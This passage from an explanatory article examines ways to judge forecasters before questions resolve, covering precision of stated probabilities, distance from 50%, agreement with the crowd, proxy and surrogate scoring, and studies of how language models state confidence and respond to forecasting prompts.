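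Rounding tests are noisy, but they use the outcomes. Rounding to the nearest 10% worsens the score by 0.0008 on average if a forecaster's digits are informative, and improves it by the same amount if the digits are meaningless and events happen at the rounded rate. A more direct check would be to take the forecasts that round to 60% and see whether events given 63% happened more often than events given 57%. This would avoid mixing the ends of the scale with the middle, but it would need a very large number of forecasts.

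### The price of faking it

The same arithmetic gives the loss from imitating finely stated probabilities. Suppose someone believes 60% and enters a whole number chosen at random from 58 to 62. The squared errors, in percentage points, are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, or 0.0002 on the Brier scale. A calibrated forecaster loses about the same amount by rounding to the nearest 5%.

Someone trying to raise their granularity weight in aggreCAT could do it with a smaller loss of accuracy. If a person who always uses multiples of five tosses a coin before each forecast and moves the forecast one percentage point up or down, their weight goes from zero to full. This worsens their score by 0.0001 per question on average, and on evenly balanced questions it would take about 40,000 resolutions to detect the loss.

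Genuine and faked precision thus differ very little in accuracy. Under these assumptions, a forecaster who stops rounding to the nearest 10 gains at most about 0.0008 per question, which hardly justifies giving fine numbers a large weight. An organiser could justify that weight only if fine numbers reliably came with some other skill, and anyone who knows about the weight can break that link by adjusting round numbers at random. Letting people enter any percentage preserves whatever information their digits contain without giving them a reason to invent digits.

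Fine distinctions between probabilities can be valuable near 0% and 100%. Rounding a well-founded 0.4% to 0% barely changes the Brier score, but under a logarithmic score the penalty is infinite if the event happens. The difference between 0.4% and 2% also matters a great deal to someone insuring against a rare disaster. Random jitter of two percentage points would erase such distinctions, but an imitator could avoid this by adding jitter only in the middle of the scale, where it does little harm.

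### How language models use the scale

By default, language models use few of the available numbers when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports.

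| Model | Most common value | Share of reports at that value | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 19 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 15 |

Between 89% and 97% of the models' reports were multiples of five. High accuracy does not explain this pattern, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it reported 100. The share was still 71% to 83% when Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 0 to 73, and the pattern also persisted when they made GPT-5.2's outputs more random.

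Dai and Wang then compared scales with different numbers of steps. They measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, using a ratio in which 1 means the confidence ratings contain all the available information. All six models, and a seventh added for this comparison, did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Results were worst on a scale from 0 to 5, which was too coarse.

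This is some evidence that giving a model more numbers to choose from does not make its confidence more informative. But the measure first sorts reports into high and low confidence, with the dividing line at 90% or 95% of the scale. It therefore shows how well models use that boundary, but cannot show whether a 63 from a model means anything different from a 60.

These are also reports of confidence in answers to questions with known solutions. Such reports can reasonably stay near the top of the scale when a model is likely to be right most of the time, whereas questions about future events call for probabilities anywhere between 0% and 100%. The figure of 15 to 28 values therefore can't be assumed to apply to AI forecasters. Anyone with the log of a forecasting benchmark could count the distinct values directly, preferably separating single forecasts from averages of several runs.

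Using few values can also cause errors. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models random numbers from 0 to 100, asked for a word or phrase to describe each probability, and then asked what number the phrase represents. They note that a model that expresses only a few distinct probabilities will often miss the original number even if it translates consistently. Most of the models translated coherently in both directions, but a few did no better than chance.

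A developer can easily make an AI forecaster use more distinct probabilities. Averaging five runs that give 60%, 65%, 65%, 70% and 70% produces 66%, and any gain in accuracy comes from the averaging rather than from the finer number. The developer could also add one line of code that shifts every multiple of five by one percentage point. A prompt telling forecasting models to avoid round numbers did not improve their accuracy.

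## Confident forecasts far from 50%

Extremity, the distance of a forecast from 50%, is arguably a better sign of skill than granularity. Good evidence often justifies a forecast far from 50%, and someone with no evidence has little reason to make one. Faking extremity also harms accuracy much more than faking granularity, because it can mean moving a forecast by 15 percentage points instead of one.

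### Why better information spreads forecasts out

When a perfectly calibrated forecaster states a probability of p, their expected Brier score on that question is p(1 − p). Averaged over all their questions, this comes to

expected Brier score = m(1 − m) − V

where m is the base rate (the share of events that happen) and V is the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from m. The derivation is short. The average of p(1 − p) is the average of p minus the average of p². Calibration makes the average of p equal to m, and the average of p² is always m² + V. The first term of the result is the score of someone who states the base rate every time, and the second is the improvement that comes from telling cases apart.

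In the earlier example with a base rate of 50%, Ana's forecasts had a variance of 0 and scored 0.25, while Ben's corrected forecasts of 80% and 20% had a variance of 0.09 and scored 0.16. Someone with calibrated forecasts of 95% and 5% would score 0.05.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 60% to each of ten candidates, then reads polls that raise five of the forecasts to 80% and lower the other five to 40%. The average forecast is still 60%, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.04 and the expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.20. More information therefore spreads out a calibrated forecaster's forecasts and improves their expected score.

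However, the formula concerns distance from the base rate, while extremity measures distance from 50%. If only one event in ten happens, someone who always says 10% is 40 points away from 50% without knowing anything about individual cases. A better-informed forecaster might say 2% for four fifths of the questions and 42% for the rest. If those forecasts are calibrated, they score 0.064 instead of 0.090, but their average distance from 50% is still 40 points, so an extremity measure can fail to detect this kind of skill at all on questions about rare events.

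### What exaggeration costs

Spreading forecasts away from 50% improves the score only if the forecaster is calibrated. Reporting q when the right probability is p worsens the expected Brier score by (q − p)², even if q looks impressive.

The table shows the case of a forecaster whose evidence supports 70%. Extremity runs from 0 (a forecast of 50%) to 1 (a forecast of 0% or 100%). The last column gives the number of similar, independent questions an organiser would have to resolve before the loss was two standard errors above zero.

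| Reported probability | Extremity | Expected Brier score | Questions needed to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.40 | 0.210 | – |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.213 | about 1,300 |
| 84.5% | 0.69 | 0.231 | about 160 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.300 | about 40 |

The extremizing formula with a constant of 2 turns a person's 70% forecast into 84.5%. This makes the forecast almost three quarters more extreme and its expected score 10% worse. To an organiser who can see only the forecasts, the person appears to have become much better informed. If the 84.5% forecast were calibrated, its expected score would be 0.131.

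The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations add little to it. Going from 70% to 75% raises extremity by a quarter and adds only 0.0025 to the expected score. But that is about 25 times the penalty for the one-point jitter that earns full granularity weight in aggreCAT, and the reward is smaller. Stretching 70% to 84.5% raises a person's extremity weight in aggreCAT by about a fifth.

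Looking confident most hurts the scores of people who know nothing. If an event is a coin toss, randomly forecasting 84.5% or 15.5% instead of 50% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.37. A track record of modest length would expose this, but an organiser who relies on surface cues usually does not have one.

### Extremity in human forecasters

Atanasov and Himmelstein measured extremity in their sample of 515 Good Judgment Project participants using only each person's first forecast on a question. Attentive forecasters tend to move towards 0% or 100% as uncertainty shrinks, so including later forecasts would have mixed confidence with updating.

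More extreme forecasters were slightly more accurate. Extremity correlated at −0.19 with error on the same questions and at −0.15 with error on the other half of a person's questions. (The paper's main correlation table omits both minus signs, but the text and the correlation matrix in the appendix include them.) A correlation of −0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy, although extremity matters more in a model that also includes closeness to peers.

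Extremity correlated at 0.32 with discrimination but only 0.05 with calibration error. The variance formula predicts roughly this pattern if bolder participants usually had better information.

But people also differ in how boldly they express what they know. Extremity on one half of the questions correlated at 0.91 with extremity on the other half, making it a much more stable trait than accuracy. It also correlated at about 0.24 with people's ratings of their own expertise, and those ratings had no relation to accuracy. Extremity is therefore probably in part a measure of self-confidence.

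In other groups, confidence has been associated with worse forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review includes a 2017 study by Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, who asked cancer researchers to predict whether preclinical findings would reproduce. Confidence correlated at 0.20 with error. The review also reports that in Tetlock's study of political experts, the experts whom policy makers, businesses and the media consulted most were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Audiences may prefer confident advisers, or experts may become overconfident because people keep asking for their opinions. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary an adviser's confidence while holding accuracy fixed.

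### Why prizes for rank reward overconfidence

MacKay points out that prizes for rank can tempt people to gamble even under a proper score. Someone who wants to finish in the top few places needs an unusually good score, and may accept a worse average to improve their chance of getting it.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters:

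- Ten skilled forecasters honestly reported estimates close to the true probabilities.
- Ten equally skilled forecasters pushed all their estimates slightly away from 50%.
- Five equally skilled forecasters took the estimate closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random.
- Ten unskilled forecasters made errors up to four times as large, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Over 10,000 runs, the five gamblers were the most likely to reach the top five. The unskilled forecasters came next, then the mild exaggerators, and the honest skilled forecasters came last.

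The gamble works because the entrants' scores are close together. On a true coin toss, an honest 50% scores 0.25, while a random 0% or 100% scores either 0 or 1. Gambling on one question out of ten worsens a person's average Brier score by 0.025 in expectation. But half the time it improves the average by 0.025, and a gain of that size is often enough to overtake equally skilled rivals.

Other kinds of distortion can also improve a forecaster's chance of ranking near the top. In a simulation with five questions about numerical quantities, a forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Misreporting the standard deviation on two of the questions raised this to 17.3%.

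Large tournaments can favour inaccurate forecasters even if nobody is trying to game them. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants, with typical errors from 0 to 30 percentage points, answering 100 questions. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best forecasters never won.

Aldous explains this with a tournament in which all 100 events are coin tosses. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores exactly 25 in total. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random expects a total of 26, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and so has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If hundreds of contestants make errors like these, some will beat the perfect forecaster by luck. In this example, every error also makes a forecast more extreme, so the winner will have looked more confident than the evidence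 allowed.

The result depends on how good the best contestants are. When Aldous raised the range of typical errors to between 15 and 45 points, more accurate contestants did win more often, though the very best still won less often than one might expect. The simulation also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Comparing two people is also much more reliable than picking a single winner. A contestant whose typical error was five points smaller than a rival's beat that rival about 75% of the time.

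The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by rank, so some of them must have been lucky. But Aldous notes that the group stayed highly accurate over hundreds of further questions, which luck would not explain.

Sempere and Lawsen also found a more serious problem in the way that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, calculated scores. The platform averaged a person's daily Brier scores over the days a question had been open, even if the question closed early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister will resign in two weeks' time, and that otherwise the question will stay open for a year and resolve as no. The forecasts from the first two weeks make up the whole score if the minister resigns, but only 2/52 of it if the minister stays. To get the best expected score, a forecaster who believes 10% should report q to minimise

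0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

which gives a q of 74%. Each daily score is proper, but the average is not. Counting an early-closing question only in proportion to the share of its planned duration that had passed would remove the incentive.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out this flaw during the US intelligence tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. Some of the reported benefit of extremizing could therefore come from the scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect is small.

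To reduce the incentive to gamble that comes from ranking, they recommend using many more questions, or replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, people have little reason to work on their forecasts, and if it rises too fast, they benefit from gambling again.

### Prompts that move language models away from 50%

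A prompt can also make a language model's forecasts more extreme, whether or not it makes them more accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered the same 100 yes-or-no questions, which covered subjects such as economics, conflict, weather and elections. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended.

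The control prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. The other 37 prompts extended or rewrote it, for example by telling the model to reason step by step, start from a base rate, imagine a debate or avoid overconfidence. Schoenegger and colleagues compared each forecast's Brier score with the same model's score on that question with the control prompt. The changes in variance in the table are calculated from the standard deviations they report.

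| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in variance of forecasts | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 | – | – |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.028 | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 17.5 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| Chain of thought | 17.2 | +0.015 | −0.011 |
| Tip for extreme forecasts | 16.0 | +0.011 | +0.006 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 | +0.009 | −0.011 |
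| Frequency in 100 similar cases | 15.2 | +0.007 | −0.014 |
| Avoid round numbers | 14.1 | −0.001 | +0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 13.7 | −0.002 | 0.000 |

In the main analysis, only the Bayesian prompt and the "propose, evaluate, select" prompt had statistically significant effects, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found significant gains from three prompts, including those about base rates and frequencies. The prompt against round numbers did not improve forecasts in either analysis.

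The Bayesian prompt told models to start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information. It moved forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt, which told models to explain their reasoning step by step, also made forecasts more extreme, but it did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it.

The change in variance helps explain the difference. If a prompt only adds random noise to forecasts, the expected Brier score rises by the added variance. If the forecasts are calibrated before and after the change, the expected score falls by that amount. With the Bayesian prompt, variance rose by 0.028 and the Brier score rose by 0.030, about what pure noise would produce. With the chain-of-thought prompt, variance rose by 0.015 and the score fell by 0.011, which is closer to the result of adding real information. The original forecasts may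 also have been too close to 50%, in which case moving them somewhat further away would have helped even without new information. These comparisons are rough because they use only 100 questions.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated Bayesian updating without doing the probabilistic reasoning behind it. The prompt supplied no news, so any "new" evidence had to come from the model's training data. A model that uses the same fact in both the prior and the update counts it twice. For example, if a fact justifies moving from 50% to 67%, counting it twice gives 80%.

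One prompt offered a $100 tip for a forecast of 0% or 100%, reduced by $2 for each percentage point away from those extremes, so a forecast of 50% earned nothing. A forecaster who cared only about the tip would always answer 0% or 100%, but the models' average distance from 50% rose by only 2.6 points, less than with the chain-of-thought prompt, which offered no money. The Brier score worsened by 0.006, which was not statistically significant. The offer had little effect on these models, but a promise in a prompt is a much weaker influence than training, which changes the model itself.

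In a second study, the researchers added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried 18 longer prompts, including some from other forecasting papers and some generated with AI companies' tools. None significantly improved accuracy in the main analysis. A prompt written by human superforecasters worsened the Brier score by 0.023. Like the Bayesian prompt, it made models give a series of revised odds before a final answer, but these odds were conditional on related events.

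### Are newer AI forecasters too timid or too bold?

The evidence on newer models is mixed, partly because some researchers tested single forecasts and others tested averages. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, describes several ways of correcting the average of repeated model forecasts. The most successful were extremizing and Platt scaling, which fits a correction to past results. Both pushed the averages towards 0% or 100%, with the largest gains for forecasts that began between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Averages of human forecasts also tend to be too close to 50%, so these gains do not show that the individual model forecasts were too close to 50%.

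Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested Platt scaling on single forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had access to news searches. On 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, Platt scaling worsened the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154, whereas averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%. An organiser therefore cannot assume that a type of correction that helped one AI forecaster will help another.

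*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that every model it tested was overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 40 points for GPT-5.2-XHigh, a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length. The reported results imply a Brier score of about 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.43 for GPT-5.2-XHigh. Always stating the base rate of 40% would score 0.24, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model that did better.

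GPT-5.2-XHigh's accuracy was similar to the other models', so its larger gap means it was more confident without being right more often. A rule that gave more weight to extreme forecasts would probably have favoured the worst-calibrated model in the test.

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Models also differ from one another, which is a reason not to assume that AI forecasters as a group are underconfident or overconfident. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four leading AI agents made similar predictions about the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration.

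Training on outcomes can change how a model uses the probability scale. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 resolved questions, using a different proper scoring rule as the reward for each copy. They tested the copies on 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved as yes.

| Reward | Brier score | Average calibration error (points) |
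|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.7 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 4.3 |
| Rule that concentrates on errors near 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 |

The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original, but their discrimination improved only a little. When one event that happened was compared with one that didn't, the model trained with the Brier reward had given the higher forecast to the event that happened 75% of the time, up from 72% before training. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning how often events of this kind happen, which can move forecasts away from 50% without much new insight into individual cases.

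The scoring rule that concentrates on errors near 50% is proper, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score, but it scores forecasts of 5% and 1% almost the same. The model trained on it was almost as badly calibrated as the original model. With limited training, two proper scoring rules can produce forecasters that differ in how far their confidence can be trusted.

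## Agreement with peers

Someone who makes extreme forecasts may be well informed or merely overconfident. An organiser cannot tell which from the forecasts' distance from 50%, but comparing them with other people's forecasts helps. A crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than those of most of its members, so a person who independently arrives at much the same forecast is probably forecasting well. In the Good Judgment Project sample, closeness to the consensus predicted accuracy better than any other measure that can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. However, this measure underrates forecasters who know something the crowd does not.

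### What distance from the consensus leaves out

The proxy score is (p − c)², where p is a person's forecast and c is the consensus. The organiser would rather know (p − θ)², where θ is the right probability given the evidence. An identity connects the two:

(p − θ)² = (p − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(p − c)(c − θ)

The second term, (c − θ)², is the consensus's own error. It is the same for everyone who answers the question, so it cannot change their ranking. The third, the cross term, is negative if the person moves from the consensus towards the right probability, which reduces their error, and positive if they move away from it. The organiser can calculate only the proxy score, because the other two terms depend on θ.

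Suppose the consensus is 60% and the right probability is 80%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Proxy score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Copier | 60% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Misinformed | 40% | 0.04 | 0.32 |

For the informed forecaster, the identity gives an avoidable error of 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0, so the expected score of 0.16 comes entirely from uncertainty that nobody can remove. The copier has an avoidable error of 0.04 but still gets a better proxy score. The informed forecaster gets the same proxy score as the misinformed one, who is just as far from the consensus on the other side.

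Over many questions, the two rankings can still match. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that the proxy score is proper exactly when the consensus is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the right probability. For example, on questions where the right probability is 80%, the consensus might be 70% half the time and 90% the other half. Someone who always says 80% then averages a proxy score of 0.01, and someone who always says 70% averages 0.02, which ranks them correctly. But a copier who sees the consensus before answering still scores 0, so the rankings match only if people's forecasts are also unrelated to the consensus's errors.

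Real crowds meet neither condition fully. Their averages tend to be too close to 50%, so Witkowski and colleagues extremized the average (moved it away from 50%) before using it as the consensus. People who read the same news also make some of the same mistakes, which makes their forecasts agree more.

In a small group, a person's own forecast can also pull the consensus towards them. In the earlier example with four forecasters, Farid's 80% had half the weight in an average of 70%. Without Farid the average would have been 60%, so Farid was 20 points from the others rather than 10. An organiser can avoid this by leaving each person out of the consensus used to score them.

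### Less noise than outcomes

Closeness to the consensus is available immediately and is usually less noisy than a score based on a single yes-or-no outcome. In the earlier example of two people whose forecasts differ by 0.1, the difference between their Brier scores on an evenly balanced question had a standard deviation of 0.1 due to luck. If the organiser instead scores them against a consensus whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.02. The organiser would then need to average over only one twenty-fifth as many questions to reduce luck to the same level.

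*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves a general version of this result. Replacing the outcome with a proxy preserves the ranking of forecasts if both have the same expected value, and makes the comparison more precise if the proxy varies less. However, adding questions doesn't remove any bias in the consensus. Scoring forecasters by closeness to the consensus should therefore work relatively well with few questions, but worse than scoring them by outcomes with many.

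Witkowski and colleagues found this pattern in the third season of the Good Judgment Project. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common, and used only forecasts from the first week of each question. For each pair, they drew 30 questions at random and scored the forecasts against the outcomes to determine the better forecaster. They then tried to predict who this was from up to 30 of the pair's other questions, using either outcomes or closeness to the consensus.

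With four questions or fewer, closeness did slightly better than outcomes. After 30 questions, closeness picked the winner 65% of the time and outcomes 71%.

Luck partly determined the winner, so these figures understate how accurately both methods identify the better forecaster. If one set of 30 outcomes identifies the better forecaster with probability x, two such sets agree with probability x² + (1 − x)². Setting this equal to 0.71 gives an x of 0.82. By the same reasoning, Witkowski and colleagues estimate that closeness identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time.

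When they also measured closeness on the same 30 questions that decided the winner, it predicted the winner 71% of the time, as often as outcomes from 30 other questions did. This comparison is more relevant to someone combining forecasts on open questions, who can already calculate closeness on those questions but must take any track record from other questions.

### Correlations with accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein calculated proxy scores for their 515 Good Judgment Project participants. Participants whose forecasts were further from the consensus tended to make larger errors, so the correlations are positive.

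| Forecasts used for the proxy score | Error on the same questions | Error on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| First forecast on each question | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The correlation of 0.60 means that agreement with peers explains 36% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 55% for a track record in the same sample. Some of the correlation probably reflects diligence, since people who keep their forecasts current will tend to follow the consensus as it changes with the news. Using only each person's first forecast avoids most of this problem, and an organiser can do this as soon as several people have answered. A more accurate consensus, perhaps built from superforecasters' answers, might give higher correlations.

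Tournament participants choose which questions to forecast and when. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) instead had everyone forecast the same events at the same times. Their main analysis covers 175 people recruited online who completed all five rounds, which were held three weeks apart. The 11 events included the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, the price of Bitcoin and the number of new COVID-19 cases.

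People's average proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with their average Brier scores. To test whether proxy scores on some events predicted accuracy on others, the researchers split the events into a group of five and a group of six in all 462 possible ways. The average correlation fell to 0.44, which is still strong for so few events. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho's slide presentation of the study, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, reports that proxy scores on one group predicted accuracy on the other almost as well as actual Brier scores did.

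The presentation uses a slightly different measure, the Brier score a person would expect if the consensus were the right probability. For a yes-or-no question this is

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = c(1 − c) + (p − c)²

The extra term, c(1 − c), is the same for everyone who answers the question at the same time, so it does not change the ranking.

### Why extremity adds to closeness

Atanasov and Himmelstein also put the cues into a joint model to see which still helped once the others were known. They used LASSO regression, which penalizes large coefficients and sets a cue's coefficient to zero if the cue improves the fit too little. They again measured cues and error on opposite halves of each person's questions. Each coefficient in the table is the change in predicted error when a cue rises by one standard deviation.

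| Cue | First run | Halves swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from consensus (first forecasts) | 0.137 | 0.098 |
| Extremity (first forecasts) | −0.060 | −0.042 |
| Frequency of updates | −0.031 | −0.033 |
| Size of updates | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Reasoning tests | −0.004 | −0.012 |

Political knowledge, self-rated expertise, an advanced degree and scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking all had coefficients of zero. Extremity came second, although it is only a weak predictor on its own.

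The example with the 60% consensus helps explain why. The informed forecaster at 80% and the misinformed one at 40% have the same proxy score, but the informed one is further from 50%. If consensus forecasts are generally too close to 50%, people who are more extreme than the consensus will be right more often than people who fall equally far short of it, so extremity helps separate the two groups. Closeness to the consensus helps separate people who are extreme in the right direction from people who are extreme in the wrong one.

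Either cue also seems less useful than it is when an organiser uses it alone. Bold forecasters tend to stray further from the consensus (the correlation is 0.30 in this sample), so a good bold forecaster looks worse on closeness. The published correlations imply that an ordinary regression using both cues would account for about 37% of the variation in accuracy. Distance from the consensus alone accounts for 27%, so extremity adds about ten percentage points.

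But extremity may correct for a fault in the consensus rather than reflect a separate skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that extremity might have added little or nothing if they had extremized the consensus more strongly. With an extremizing constant of 2, for example, a 60% consensus becomes 69%. The forecaster at 80% then has a proxy score of 0.01 and the one at 40% has 0.09, so closeness to the consensus alone can distinguish them.

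The two cues remained useful when the model also included a track record. Atanasov and Himmelstein added forecasters' accuracy on one half of the questions and measured closeness to the consensus and extremity on the other half, where they were predicting accuracy. Distance from the consensus had the largest single coefficient, at 0.109 in one run and 0.116 in the other. The model split the track record into two overlapping measures, overall accuracy and the accuracy of last forecasts, and their coefficients add up to about the same amount. An organiser with some resolved questions therefore still has reason to look at how people are forecasting the open ones.

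### Weak forecasters are easier to spot than outstanding ones

Himmelstein and colleagues found that closeness to peers separated poor forecasters from the rest better than it separated good forecasters from one another. They suggest that 11 events may have been too few to distinguish the strongest forecasters. Shared errors would also produce this pattern.

Suppose the consensus is always ten points too low. A perfect forecaster is then ten points away from it, for a proxy score of 0.01. An ordinary forecaster shares the crowd's mistake and adds an unrelated error of five points, for a proxy score of 0.0025 and a true squared error of 0.0125. A poor forecaster shares the same mistake but adds an unrelated error of 30 points, for a proxy score of 0.09 and a true squared error of 0.10. Ranking by proxy score correctly puts the poor forecaster last but puts the ordinary forecaster above the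 perfect one.

An organiser can still benefit a lot from avoiding poor forecasters. After each round, Himmelstein and colleagues ranked people by their proxy scores so far and examined the later forecasts of those at the top. A single top-ranked person was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. The same person came first in every round, so to check that the result was not luck, they also drew people at random from the top 50. The advantage remained. Selection helped by reducing the chance of very large errors, but averaging over a big crowd also does this, and selection did not make the full crowd's forecast more accurate.

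Atanasov and Himmelstein similarly expect closeness to be most useful for assembling a small group that forecasts as well as a large one, and less useful for finding accurate people with unusual views.

Rewarding forecasters for closeness to the consensus creates worse incentives than the correlations suggest, because the best report is then whatever a person expects the consensus to be. An informed forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely but expects a consensus of 60% does best by reporting 60%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a game that rewards two players for giving an image the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will just write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

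Participants in the 515-person sample could not copy the consensus because they could not see it. Anyone who can see it, including an AI system that can look up a market price, can easily match it exactly. Unlike faking extremity, copying the consensus doesn't have to harm accuracy, because the consensus is often better than the forecast the copier would have made. But a copied forecast gives the crowd no new information.

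### Ways to reduce the bias towards the crowd

Researchers have proposed several other ways to score people against their peers. Each relies on some assumption about how the peers go wrong.

**Decision similarity** is the simplest measure of agreement. It turns every forecast into a yes or a no, depending on which side of 50% it falls, and measures how often a forecaster agrees with each of the others. If peers are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the forecaster's, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time will agree with them on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. If peers are right less than half the time, the less accurate forecaster will agree with them more often.

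According to Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) found rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 between similarity to peers and accuracy, with 0.84 in Good Judgment Project data. These are rank correlations with accuracy on the same questions, so they are not comparable with the 0.60 for proxy scores. The method also treats 51% and 99% as the same answer, which discards much of the information in a probability forecast.

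**Reciprocal scoring** asks people to predict the median forecast of a separate group, so they can't influence the answer used to score them, and collusion is harder. Lehmann describes a trial by Karger and colleagues (2021) in which 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no reward for accuracy, a proper score based on outcomes, or a reward for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. This last reward produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no reward. The trial is evidence that the incentive works when people respect the reference group, but it did not test whether reciprocal scores identify skilled forecasters.

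**Asking people to predict others' answers** can reveal when the majority is wrong. Suppose 65% of people answer yes to a question, but respondents expected, on average, that 80% would. "No" is more popular than expected (35% rather than 20%), so the "surprisingly popular" method selects it. The reasoning is that people who know the correct but unusual answer often also know the common mistake.

A version for probabilities, called minimal pivoting, doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average prediction of what others would say. If the forecasts average 60% and people expected the others to average 50%, the result is 70%, which is closer to the right answer of 80% in the earlier example. These methods require each forecaster to give a second answer to every question. Himmelstein and colleagues report that people's predictions of what others believe can also be used to evaluate the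 forecasters.

**Surrogate scoring** tries to correct the bias mathematically. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show that an unreliable answer can stand in for the outcome if its error rates are known. Let e₁ be the share of events that happen but for which the provisional answer is no, and e₀ the share that do not happen but for which it is yes. When the provisional answer is yes, the forecaster receives

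[(1 − e₀) × (score if yes) − e₁ × (score if no)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

and when it is no, the roles of yes and no are reversed. Suppose e₁ is 30% and e₀ is 10%. Someone who forecasts 80% would have a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not. The formula gives −0.26 for a provisional yes and 0.74 for a provisional no. If the event happens, the average is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04, and if it does not, the average is 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64. On average, the forecaster gets exactly the Brier score they would have received from the outcome, though single scores are much noisier.

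*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen) estimates the error rates without outcomes, using patterns of agreement across many questions. It assumes that the questions are similar enough for a person to have the same error rates on all of them, and that people's information is independent given the outcome. The organiser also has to know whether yes or no is the more common outcome, because the answers alone can't rule out that everyone has the two reversed. A tournament that mixes elections, coups and interest rates probably strains the assumption of similar questions.

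In tests on 14 datasets of human forecasts, surrogate scores tracked accuracy slightly better than proxy scores did. *Replication Markets* (2020) used surrogate scoring for forecasts about scientific claims but, without outcomes, could not establish whether it had found the best experts.

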